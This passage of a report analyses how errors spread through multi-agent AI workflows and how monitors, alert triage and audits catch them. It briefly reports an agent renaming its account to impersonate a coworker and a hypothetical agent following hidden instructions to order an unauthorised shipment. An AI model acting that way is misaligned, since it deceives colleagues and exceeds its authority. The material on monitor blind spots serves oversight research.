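The formula also leaves out later correction. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error into a sound run and a 5% chance of correcting a faulty one. After 50 steps, about 84% of runs are sound. But some of those runs were faulty for a while, and if the agent emailed the supplier during that time, the correction came too late. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents fail on long tasks mainly because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often.

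### Four routes from one step to the next

The series formula treats all errors the same, but faults reach later steps in at least four ways, and a safeguard against one may have no effect on another.

The invoice fault spreads because each step accepts wrong content from the step before. A check at any handoff can stop the fault by comparing the content with an independent source.

A fault can also spread through shared memory or records, without any messages between agents. If the invoice agent has stored a false note that the supplier bills in US dollars, correcting the first invoice doesn't prevent the same error on later ones while the note remains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the routes can combine: a retrieved statement introduces a false assumption, memory preserves it, another agent reuses it, and an action based on it changes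 an outside system in a way that no checkpoint can undo.

Retries spread a different kind of fault, because the content of the requests may be perfectly correct. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on keeping large services running, gives the example of a database beneath three layers of software. Each layer makes up to three retries, or four attempts in total. If the database is overloaded and every attempt fails, one action by a user can produce

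4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts

on a database that already had too much to do. An agent that responds to an error by calling its tool again adds another layer. If it also makes four attempts, the total rises to 256.

The overload can then sustain itself. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. The 100 that fail are retried a second later on top of the usual traffic, so 10,200 arrive and 200 fail, then 300, and so on. Eventually the server may crash and pass its load to its neighbours. Even if traffic falls to 9,000 a second, the server may not recover, because it uses its capacity on requests that will fail. Google recommends waiting a random and increasing time between attempts, retrying at only one layer, and setting a retry budget, for example 60 a minute per process, after which failed requests are not retried.

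Repeated requests are harder to recognise when they come from agents. Conventional software can attach a key to a request so that the receiver recognises a repeat, but an agent's model writes the request afresh each time, as Wang and colleagues point out. The second version may differ from the first, so a key derived from the original may not match it.

Faults with a common cause can look like a cascade even though nothing has spread. If a vendor replaces the model beneath five agents and all five start to misread dates, checking the messages between them won't help much. Even a small common cause can undo most of the benefit of extra checks. If three agents check the same invoice and each misses 5% of faults independently, all three miss about one fault in 8,000. If a tenth of each agent's misses come from a cause all three share, they all miss about one in 200.

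In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared local and common faults by planting errors in six kinds of multi-agent workflow that answered questions about Wikipedia articles. An error in one agent's input lowered average accuracy by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in the input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. In these tests, at least, agents that still had a clean copy of the evidence limited the damage.

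### A false claim among agents that read one another

Models borrowed from the study of epidemics describe the first route in more detail. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows a single false claim through a group of agents. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if the output mentions the claim only to reject it.

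The model represents the group as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. An arrow runs from agent j to agent i if i reads what j writes. Work proceeds in rounds, and s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The update equation is

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim. They drop it with probability δ per round, through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check. The second term covers agents that don't yet hold it. Each message from an agent that holds the claim passes it on with probability β. The product Π_j runs over every agent that i reads and gives the chance that none of them passes on the claim, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one does.

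While the claim is still rare, the equation simplifies, and the claim spreads if

βρ(A) > δ

Here A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the factor by which exposure to the claim multiplies each round once the fastest-growing pattern dominates.

Three agents that all read one another make this concrete. Their table is

| | Reads agent 1 | Reads agent 2 | Reads agent 3 |
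|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three agents reads the other two. If each holds the claim with a small probability s, each has an exposure of 2s, so ρ is 2. When β is 0.2 and δ is 0.3, βρ is 0.4, which exceeds δ, and early adoption grows by a factor of 1 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1 per round. When β is 0.1 instead, the factor is 0.9 and the claim dies out.

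Above the threshold, the claim can spread without every agent ending up believing it. With β at 0.2, the full equation levels off at an adoption probability of about 23%, because at that level agents drop the claim as fast as others pick it up.

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from tests with five agents, five rounds and 20 trials per arrangement. The values of ρ below follow from their descriptions of the graphs.

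| Arrangement | ρ | β | δ | Average adoption at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a hub exchanges messages with four others) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh (everyone reads everyone) | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The close match between the fitted and observed curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because each fit adjusts two parameters to match four points. The "claim" in these tests was also a random codeword with no meaning for the task, so the agents had no reason to reject it. The tiny values of δ are therefore very weak evidence of how often agents correct real mistakes. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to false claims with real content, the typical error was around 17 percentage points of adoption, compared with 3 to 7 for the codewords.

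Researchers planted a false claim in six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. In five, every agent had adopted it by the end, and in the sixth an average of 89% had, even though some of the groups included a reviewer. In LangGraph, where a supervisor hands out the work, a false claim reached every agent when it began with the supervisor, but only 9.7% when it began with a worker. That is a good reason to check a supervisor's messages first.

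### One pass along a chain

The one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero because no agent's output ever returns to that agent. The amplification condition then becomes 0 > δ, which is never true, yet the claim reached 92% adoption. The condition tests whether feedback can sustain a claim, but a false claim can travel down the whole chain and do all its damage in a single pass, without feedback.

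In a single pass, the probability that a claim reaches the last agent is the product of the probabilities at each handoff. *Contagion Networks* (2026) makes the same assumption in its model of how preferences pass from one agent to the next. With a probability of 0.92 at each of four handoffs, the claim reaches the last agent with probability 0.92⁴, or about 0.72. The tests lasted five rounds, so a handoff that fails once can be repeated. With five attempts to complete four handoffs, the probability rises to about 0.95.

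Most business workflows, including the invoice run, are closer to a single pass than a discussion, so the product of the handoff probabilities describes them better. It also helps in deciding where to place a monitor. Suppose a check blocks 80% of false claims at one handoff. The chance that the last agent receives the claim falls from 0.72 to 0.14 wherever the check is placed. But the expected number of agents that adopt the claim, counting the first, falls from 4.3 to 1.7 if the check is at the first handoff and only to 3.7 if it is at the last. The check's position therefore doesn't matter if the only concern is the final payment, but an early check is much better if every step writes to a ledger or sends an email.

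### Whether more links mean more spread

Agents that read more of one another's work can catch more errors, but they can also pick up more. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, put both effects into one calculation. In their model, an agent that sees a false claim may reject it before repeating it. If all agents behave alike, the claim spreads when

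q × τ × ρ(A) > 1

where q is the chance that an agent exposed to the claim goes on to repeat it, and τ is the exposure that each link carries before the sender corrects itself.

In one example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time on their own. If each takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours, it needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, 16 neighbours give a safe spreading factor of 0.64, but 30 give an unsafe 1.2. If q is two thirds, even 16 neighbours give 1.28, so no network in this model can be both safe and 90% accurate. The accuracy figure depends on the agents' opinions being independent, which is optimistic for agents that run on the same model.

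Crossing the threshold makes an outbreak more likely but not certain. In simulations with q at one third, the claim reached at least seven of the 32 agents in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours and in 19.6% of runs with 30.

The result changes if each sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers. Adding readers then weakens every link, and the threshold no longer depends on the number of links. It isn't clear which assumption fits real agents. In a small test of six agents running on Grok 4.3, Niu and colleagues found that a third of readers adopted the false claim whether the first agent had two, four or five readers, so more readers meant more spread. The fits by Xie and colleagues are closer to the fixed-influence assumption. Between the star and the mesh, ρ doubles, but β falls so much that βρ rises only from 1.34 to 1.48. Both experiments are too small to show which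 assumption is right.

### Containing the spread

Xie and colleagues then built a defence that sits between the agents without changing the links between them. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes claims that agree with the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. Its three modes differ in how they treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. "Speed" lets them through with a warning label, "Balanced" verifies those from influential agents, and "Strict" verifies all of them.

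They compared these modes with three other defences in three frameworks. The figures are averages over all the attack settings.

| Defence | Final output free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Guardrail on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
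| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The guardrail and the routing rules mostly stopped the claim by halting the work. A company that looked only at the first column would think they worked fairly well.

Some results were worse than the averages. In one setting with LangGraph, Speed kept only 58% of final outputs clean. The defence could also check claims against a knowledge base built for these tasks. An accounts department would need an equivalent source that it trusted, such as the original invoices and orders.

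The most useful result for anyone designing a monitor is that detection without rollback or isolation didn't reliably stop the spread. In tests that removed one part of the defence at a time, the version without the part that blocks or returns bad claims still split and screened every message and used nearly five times as many tokens as the undefended system. Only 3.1% of its final outputs were clean, against 2.2% with no defence. Delay also made things worse. A correction at the second step came after an average of one round of polluted work, compared with 3.9 rounds for a correction at the sixth.

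The amplification condition is a poor way to judge the defence. In LangGraph, Strict mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.04 and final adoption from 80% to 4%. But the fitted δ was zero with the defence running, so βρ still exceeded δ, which under the condition means the claim was still spreading. The defence had slowed the claim enough for the run to end before it spread far. Xie and colleagues call the related ratio βρ/δ a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

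### REPA: from single agents to the whole workflow

Using a single β for every agent is crude because some agents repeat whatever they read and others check it. Yu and colleagues therefore measure each agent separately and combine the results in a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

They run the same question twice, once clean and once with a planted error. A model judge compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives four scores, for factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task. From many such pairs, REPA estimates two tables of weights for each agent:

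- change in input = A × (planted change and changes in the outputs the agent reads)
- change in output = M × change in input

This A is a set of fitted weights, unlike the table of zeros and ones in the epidemic model. To predict the effect of a new error, REPA starts with the measured change where the error enters and works forward through the agents in order. At each agent, it uses the predicted upstream changes, not the measured ones.

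With a single score instead of four, the arithmetic is short. Suppose the agent that reads the invoice passes on 0.8 of a change in its input. The agent that matches it to an order passes on half of what it receives, or 0.4. The agent that writes to the supplier reads both, weights them equally, and passes on 0.9 of the result. The predicted change in the letter is

0.9 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.54

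This adds up the contributions of two paths, 0.36 directly from the reader and 0.18 through the matcher. If agents go back and forth, REPA treats each turn as a separate point in a longer one-way graph. The sum is therefore always finite, and the model needs no threshold.

The tests covered six workflows and three of Alibaba's Qwen models. Yu and colleagues used REPA to rank conditions by how much errors would change the output, then compared that ranking with the measured one. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. A regression that predicted the final change directly from the planted one, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.36 to 0.58, so the structure of the workflow does help predict where errors go.

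REPA predicted the size of the effects much less accurately. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. In a wider test across ten subjects, its average error was 0.02 for questions about DNA and 0.39 for questions about photosynthesis, although it ranked the conditions well for both. A company could reasonably use such a model to decide which step to guard first, but the size predictions are too rough for forecasting losses.

 

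Yu and colleagues also used the measurements to choose where to intervene. Disabling some of the agents cut accuracy to about 17%. Repairing only the agent they identified with REPA's diagnostic brought it back to about 31%, compared with 32% for the undamaged workflow. In a separate test, giving retrieved documents to one selected agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens.

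REPA assumes that responses are proportional, so doubling the change in an agent's input doubles the predicted change in its output. A real agent may ignore a small discrepancy and reject a glaring one. The model also requires a fixed workflow, around 100 measurements per agent, and a measurement of the error where it enters. A company won't have that last measurement for a fault that nobody has noticed. The judge's scores measure how much the text changed, not whether the task failed. For the main predictions, the judge also received details of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat them as evidence.

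### What the models leave out

None of these models accounts for how much harm a fault does. An agent that repeats a wrong currency in an internal note and an agent that pays an invoice in that currency both count as one adoption. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent needed information from a coworker, renamed its own account to that coworker's name, sent its question to someone else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Only the renaming and the message, out of 201 events in the log, changed anything outside the agent, but a model that counts steps or claims gives them no extra weight.

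The epidemic equation also assumes that each message has an independent chance of persuading its recipient. If all the agents run on one model, a claim that convinces the first will probably convince the rest. Average adoption of 50% could then mean that half the agents adopt the claim in every run, or that all of them adopt it in half the runs. Disagreement between agents would reveal the fault in the first case but not in the second, so the two cases call for different monitoring.

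The models barely represent people or monitors either. Xie and colleagues' equation combines forgetting, self-correction and outside checks in one constant, δ, so it can't show what an extra reviewer would add or what happens when that reviewer is busy. Each model also follows one route at a time, so none covers a fault that moves from one route to another, such as a wrong account number that makes the bank reject a payment, setting off retries that overload the ledger.

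The fitted numbers come from small groups of agents on short test tasks, so a company has no reason to expect the same numbers in its own workflow. It could measure its own by planting wrong records in a copy of the workflow and counting how many pass through each handoff. If the true pass-through rate is near 0.92, the company would need about 110 planted records per handoff to estimate it to within five percentage points.

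## How alerts are triaged, and the arithmetic of rare faults

Even a monitor at the right step only raises an alert, and someone then has to decide how to respond. A participant in NIST's workshops complained that the plan for responding was unclear, although published guidance on incident handling covers much of it.

### One alert, from arrival to repair

Suppose the run with the misread Canadian invoice ends at ten in the morning, and the bank will send the transfer at midnight. A model judge then rereads the original page and finds "CAD" at the bottom. It raises three alerts because the wrong currency appears in the extracted record, the ledger entry and the letter to the supplier.

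The three alerts share a trace identifier, so software can merge them into one case. It shouldn't merge much more than that. If it also adds every other currency alert from the same week, a reviewer may correct only one of six invoices before closing the case.

The reviewer then checks that the alert is real and decides how urgent it is, in the order set out in NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). NIST advises against handling incidents first come, first served, because resources are limited, and suggests setting priorities by factors such as the effect on operations and how easily the organisation can recover. But NIST wrote this guidance for cyberattacks and policy breaches, and a misread currency hardly fits its definition of an incident, since the agent had permission to fill in the field. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response*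 (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, uses a broader term, "AI incident", for behaviour that unexpectedly departs from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what an organisation or society will tolerate. To apply that definition, the company would still have to decide how large an overpayment it tolerates.

Harm, reversibility and the number of dependent steps should determine the severity here. The company stands to lose 13,440 US dollars. It can cancel the transfer until midnight, but after that it needs the supplier's cooperation. Four later steps used the wrong field. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which adapts NIST's guidance to AI, covers dependent steps under "blast radius", meaning how far the damage can reach.

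Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* sets four levels of severity for agents and allows 15 minutes for triage.

| Level | Situation | Respond within |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | The agent has harmed people or systems, or is doing so now | 1 hour |
| P1 | The agent got around a policy and could cause harm | 4 hours |
| P2 | The agent behaved abnormally, with no confirmed harm | 24 hours |
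| P3 | A setting is wrong, with no effect on users | 1 week |

The invoice looks like a P2 at ten in the morning because no money has left the account. A reviewer who uses the full 24 hours will open the case ten hours after the transfer. The response time should therefore depend on both the harm so far and the next action that is hard to undo. Microsoft has a category for failures that spread between agents, but it is separate from the level, so a spreading fault doesn't automatically become more urgent.

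### Stop first or investigate first

Holding this transfer for an hour is an easy decision because the payment isn't due until midnight. Stopping the agent is harder to justify, since it would delay every other invoice too.

The AI Safety Institute considers this kind of choice a weak point in applying NIST's guidance to AI. Conventional containment isolates a server or an account, but an agent's behaviour depends on a model, its data and outside services. This makes it hard to know which part to switch off, so a company may shut down everything to be safe. In one of the institute's hypothetical cases, a production-planning agent reads a report with hidden instructions and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. With finer controls, the company could block that order and let the agent's other work continue. The case illustrates the goal but isn't evidence that such controls work.

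If an attacker may be directing the agent, a broad halt makes more sense. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queues and saving a copy of its working environment. Even Microsoft's milder option of switching the agent to read-only mode would be excessive for the misread currency.

Containment can also destroy evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI's containment measures include resetting an agent's memory, which could erase a note that explains the fault. The coalition therefore recommends making copies before containment. Ordinary incident guidance already calls for preserving logs, and the coalition recommends saving the model's raw outputs too, because a second run may not reproduce them.

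With the transfer on hold, the reviewer opens the trace. The currency is CAD on the page but USD in the first record, so the fault entered at step one. AWS recommends comparing anomalies with the dates of software changes, such as a switch to a new model.

The reviewer also searches forwards and finds that the agent has stored a false note about the supplier's currency, which may have affected invoices that raised no alert. NIST warns that if a team searches only superficially beyond the known targets, it may underestimate an incident and let it continue. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on agent systems, suggests invalidating a compromised item and everything that depends on it, which can avoid a full restoration. This works only if the software has recorded those dependencies, so the review argues that teams should specify recovery when they deploy an agent.

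The team cancels the transfer, reverses the ledger entry, corrects the letter and deletes the note. NIST also recommends inspecting a backup for problems before restoring it, and confirming that the restored system works properly before returning it to service.

### Recording the verdict and changing the monitor

The reviewer closes the case as a real fault, a false alarm or undecided. The record should also include the first faulty step and the times of the fault, the alert and the hold, because the company needs them to calculate its detection delay. *SoK* recommends turning each incident into a regression test, which engineers rerun after every change to check that the fault hasn't returned. Here the test would be a Canadian invoice with the currency in small print.

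Verdicts also help engineers tune the monitor. However, reviewers see only what the monitor flagged, so their verdicts reveal its false alarms but not the faults it missed. A team that tunes only on verdicts will tend to make the monitor flag less, whether or not it is becoming more accurate.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automated most of the procedure. After each tool call, the system selects the rules for that tool and asks the agent whether an incident has occurred. If so, the agent contains the damage, repairs it with its own tools and ends the task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans. In tests on coding, robot and computer-use agents, the system detected over 90% of incidents and repaired over 95%.

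These rates are encouraging, but the agent that caused the incident also judges and repairs it, so a misunderstanding that led to the fault could also keep the agent from noticing it. The new rules can also be too broad. In one of the paper's examples, the agent copied a sensitive file to an unprotected folder, and the resulting rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders to users' folders. A person should probably review such rules before they take effect, because each one may add false alarms.

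### Why most alerts can be false

The invoice alert was right, but when faults are rare, most alerts can be wrong even if the monitor is good. People often overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) discusses the fallacy for alarms about damaged structures and describes it as giving too little weight to how common an event is in general.

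Suppose a company makes 100,000 agent runs a day, of which 100 are faulty, and can choose between two monitors.

| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Faulty runs flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Sound runs flagged | 1,998 | about 100 |
| All runs flagged | 2,093 | about 180 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 44% |
| Review time at five minutes each | 174 hours | 15 hours |
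| Faulty runs missed | 5 | 20 |

The sensitive monitor wrongly flags only one sound run in 50, but there are 99,900 sound runs. In general, if b is the share of runs that are faulty, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = r × b / [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

Better recall hardly improves precision. If the sensitive monitor caught every fault, its precision would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Halving its false-positive rate instead would raise precision to 8.7%.

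False alarms can also hide a surge in faults. If the number of faulty runs triples to 300 a day, the sensitive monitor's alerts rise by only 9%, which a busy team might attribute to chance. The strict monitor's alerts rise by almost 90%.

One way to improve this trade-off is to run a check that uses little compute on every run, then a more compute-intensive check on the flagged ones. Srikumar reports that Anthropic used such a design to cut the extra compute needed for one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1%. Suppose a second check on the sensitive monitor's 2,093 alerts keeps 90% of the real faults and 5% of the false alarms. Reviewers would receive about 185 alerts, of which 46% are real, and the two checks together would catch 85 or 86 of the 100 faults. This is better than the strict monitor for roughly the same review time, provided the second check doesn't repeat the first one's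 mistakes.

The second check also has to look at the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts written by AI. The reviewer was told that looking up a figure takes 3 minutes and that a missed error loses 10 hours, which made a full check worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%. It almost always checked everything or nothing, and switched near that rate. A model judge told that one run in 1,000 is faulty might therefore check nothing.

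### What twenty missed faults may cost

The strict monitor saves 159 hours of review a day but misses 15 more faults than the sensitive one. The sensitive monitor therefore requires an extra 10.6 hours of review for each additional fault it finds. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs 50 dollars, that comes to about 530 dollars per additional fault. The sensitive monitor is worth the money if catching one of those faults saves more than that on average.

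The company loses 1,000 dollars a day if the strict monitor's 20 missed faults are typing errors that cost 50 dollars each to fix, and 268,800 dollars a day if they are all like the misread invoice. Because missed faults can cost this much, low precision alone is not a reason to reject a monitor.

Missed faults may also be worse than average, because a fault that resembles normal work is harder for a monitor to catch and harder for anyone to notice later. The figure of 20 leaves out any later faults that the missed ones cause.

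But the sensitive monitor's advantage depends on its reviewers. If they recognise 95% of the real faults among the strict monitor's alerts, they stop 76 faults a day. If that share falls to 80% with the sensitive monitor, where about 21 of every 22 alerts are false, they still stop 76, and the extra 159 hours of review stop no additional faults. Reviewers' accuracy in practice has to be measured by experiment.

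Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this problem with 125 actions by coding agents, mostly chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 50 decisions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further decision, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 72% of actions let 22% through. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that the rate of decline was not fitted to real people. The simulation gives the reviewer no rest, so the best share of actions to send to a team that works in shifts could be quite different.

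### The cost of waiting

If an agent performs ten actions a minute, it will perform 300 more while an alert waits 30 minutes for a reviewer. If one in ten of those uses the faulty result, the team has 30 actions to check and perhaps undo. At that rate, Microsoft's one-hour limit for its most serious level allows 600 actions, and the 24-hour limit for P2 allows 14,400.

Pausing every flagged run would avoid this, but it would also delay sound runs. The sensitive monitor flags 21 sound runs for each faulty one, so pausing is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a faulty run is more than 21 times the harm from delaying a sound one. For the strict monitor, the ratio is only 1.25. A reasonable compromise is to let a flagged run continue with reversible steps and hold anything hard to undo, such as a payment or an email.

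A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alert can close 12 an hour, so seven reviewers on duty around the clock can close 2,016 a day. The sensitive monitor produces 2,093 a day, so the backlog grows by 77 alerts a day. After a month, a new alert waits more than 27 hours.

Waits become long even before the team reaches its limit, because alerts bunch together. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate of a per hour, and one reviewer closes c per hour with widely varying review times, the standard formula gives

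average wait in hours = (a / c) / (c − a)

The next table applies it to a single reviewer on duty at all times, with c at 12.

| Alerts per day | Alerts per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 7.5 | 8 minutes |
| 240 | 10 | 25 minutes |
| 264 | 11 | 55 minutes |
| 288 | 12 | Grows without limit |

This reviewer can manage the strict monitor's 180 alerts a day, but an increase of less than half would make the average wait almost seven times as long. During a cascade, waits would probably be longer than the formula predicts, because one fault can set off many alerts at once, just when a quick response matters most. Grouping duplicate alerts helps reduce these waits.

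*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents can produce more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue. When the load exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A team could also shorten the queue by raising the monitor's threshold, but then some faults would go through without review.

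### Auditing the runs that nobody flagged

The only direct way to find out what a monitor misses is to inspect runs that it didn't flag. If a share p of them is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives a useful approximation:

upper limit on p ≈ 3 / n, with 95% confidence

If auditors find no faults in 300 unflagged runs, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of all unflagged runs are faulty. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it needs 3,000 runs without a fault, or 250 hours of review at five minutes per run.

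When faults are rare, even an audit that finds none is weak evidence that the monitor misses few. The strict monitor leaves 99,820 runs a day unflagged, so an upper limit of 1% on their fault rate still allows almost 1,000 missed faults a day, ten times the true total of 100. Finding no faults in 3,000 audited runs lowers the limit to 0.1%, which allows about 100 missed faults a day. Since the monitor catches 80, its recall could be as low as 44%.

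The company could spread the work by auditing 100 runs a day for a month, but the result would describe a single fault rate only if that rate stayed constant all month. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through, the count has to start again. The auditors must also be able to recognise faults, which for an invoice means comparing the record with the original page. If they recognise only 80% of faults, an upper limit of 1% on the fault rate rises to 1.25%.

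A purely random sample is also as likely to include a 20-dollar invoice as a 200,000-dollar one. Auditing large payments at a higher rate gives more information about the money at risk. The company then has to weight the results to estimate the overall fault rate, because runs with large payments are overrepresented in the sample.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a related arrangement for food benefits in the United States. The AI flagged possible payment errors for review, and in a combined approach staff also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review. In a test where the AI detected fewer errors, 17 jurisdictions met the payment error target with AI flags alone and 25 with the combined approach. But failed corrections of flagged errors hurt the combined approach more than missed flags did, because flagged cases received no ordinary review afterwards.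 By the same reasoning, an audit of agents should also include some alerts that reviewers have already closed.

### Which alert to open first

Many monitors estimate the probability that a run is faulty, but the most probable fault may not be the one to review first. Suppose three alerts arrive together.

| Alert | Chance of a fault | Loss if nobody acts | Expected loss | Review time | Expected loss per minute of review |
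|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate reminder to a supplier | 90% | $20 | $18 | 2 minutes | $9 |
| Wrong currency on a payment | 30% | $13,440 | $4,032 | 5 minutes | $806 |
| Changed bank account on a large payment | 4% | $250,000 | $10,000 | 40 minutes | $250 |

Ranking by probability puts the reminder first, but ranking by expected loss (probability multiplied by harm) puts the changed bank account first. If reviewers are short of time, the last column is a better guide, and it puts the wrong currency first. Deadlines can change the order again. If the large payment leaves in 45 minutes and the wrong currency can wait until midnight, the bank account should come first. If the large payment has already gone, the review can save only what the company might recover.

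Ranking alerts by expected harm keeps small faults at the bottom of the queue, even when they share a cause that will produce hundreds more. Grouping faults by likely cause and adding up their losses would help, as would reserving some review time for low-ranked alerts.

The calculation also needs figures that companies rarely have. They can easily measure review times and can estimate precision from reviewers' verdicts, but the number of faulty runs and the monitor's recall both depend on faults nobody has found. The agents' accuracy also predicts the workload poorly. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one system needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. At 100,000 runs a day and five minutes per review, that difference would amount to 800 hours of review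 a day.

Losses are often guesses too. Turan assigned a loss of 50 to letting through an action that the monitor should have blocked and a loss of 1 to a false alarm. Before accounting for tired reviewers, sending almost everything to a person gave the lowest total loss, and Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would give a different answer. What counts as risky is also open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers, and the "pragmatic" one labeled 87 safe while the "cautious" one labeled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that.

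Planted faults can be used to estimate two of the missing figures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting known errors among the items awaiting approval and measuring how many the reviewers catch. A company could also plant faults before the monitor to estimate the monitor's recall. But it can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and a monitor is likely to be better at catching those than faults nobody expected.

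## Experiments that follow errors through long and multi-agent tasks

A monitor that misses 20 faults a day leaves 20 errors a day in the workflow, and how much damage they do depends on how later steps handle them. Several research groups have studied this by giving long tasks to language models, working alone or in teams, and measuring how errors grow, shrink or multiply.

### One model over many steps

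*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how damage builds up in a document over pairs of edits, where the second edit reverses the first. For example, a model splits a company's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a fresh session, merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so nobody has to write out a correct answer.

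The three Microsoft researchers chained ten pairs, so each run had 20 edits. They tested 19 models on 310 sets of real documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounting, crystallography and recipes. The documents were mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it didn't need. The models made all the errors themselves. After each pair of edits, a program written for that kind of document scored the result's similarity to the original, given here out of 100.

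| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs that lost 10 or more points in a single pair of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 80% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The study's headline figure, that models corrupt 25% of a document, is the average loss for the top three models in the table. The average across all 19 models was 50%. Both figures are losses on the similarity scale, not the percentage of lines that were wrong. In a recipe, for example, the ingredients make up 40% of the score, and one badly wrong quantity can lower the score a lot.

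Most of the damage came in sudden drops. For every model, pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss, while many other pairs left the document almost intact. On average, scores also fell more slowly over time. If each pair had destroyed the same share as the first, GPT 5.4 would have finished at about 56 instead of 71.5. One possible reason is that the damage was concentrated in certain documents. Another is that most documents had fewer than ten possible pairs of edits, so later rounds repeated earlier edits.

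A sudden loss should be easier for a monitor to catch than a slow decline, but that depends on what the monitor compares. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. Counting the ledger's entries before and after each edit would catch a deletion but not a changed amount. A model judge may also miss the changed amount. Laban and colleagues tried general-purpose similarity measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, and these explained at most 25% of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs.

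Results from short trials poorly predicted results from long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. Removing the irrelevant material raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 after 20. GPT 5.4 also scored lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000.

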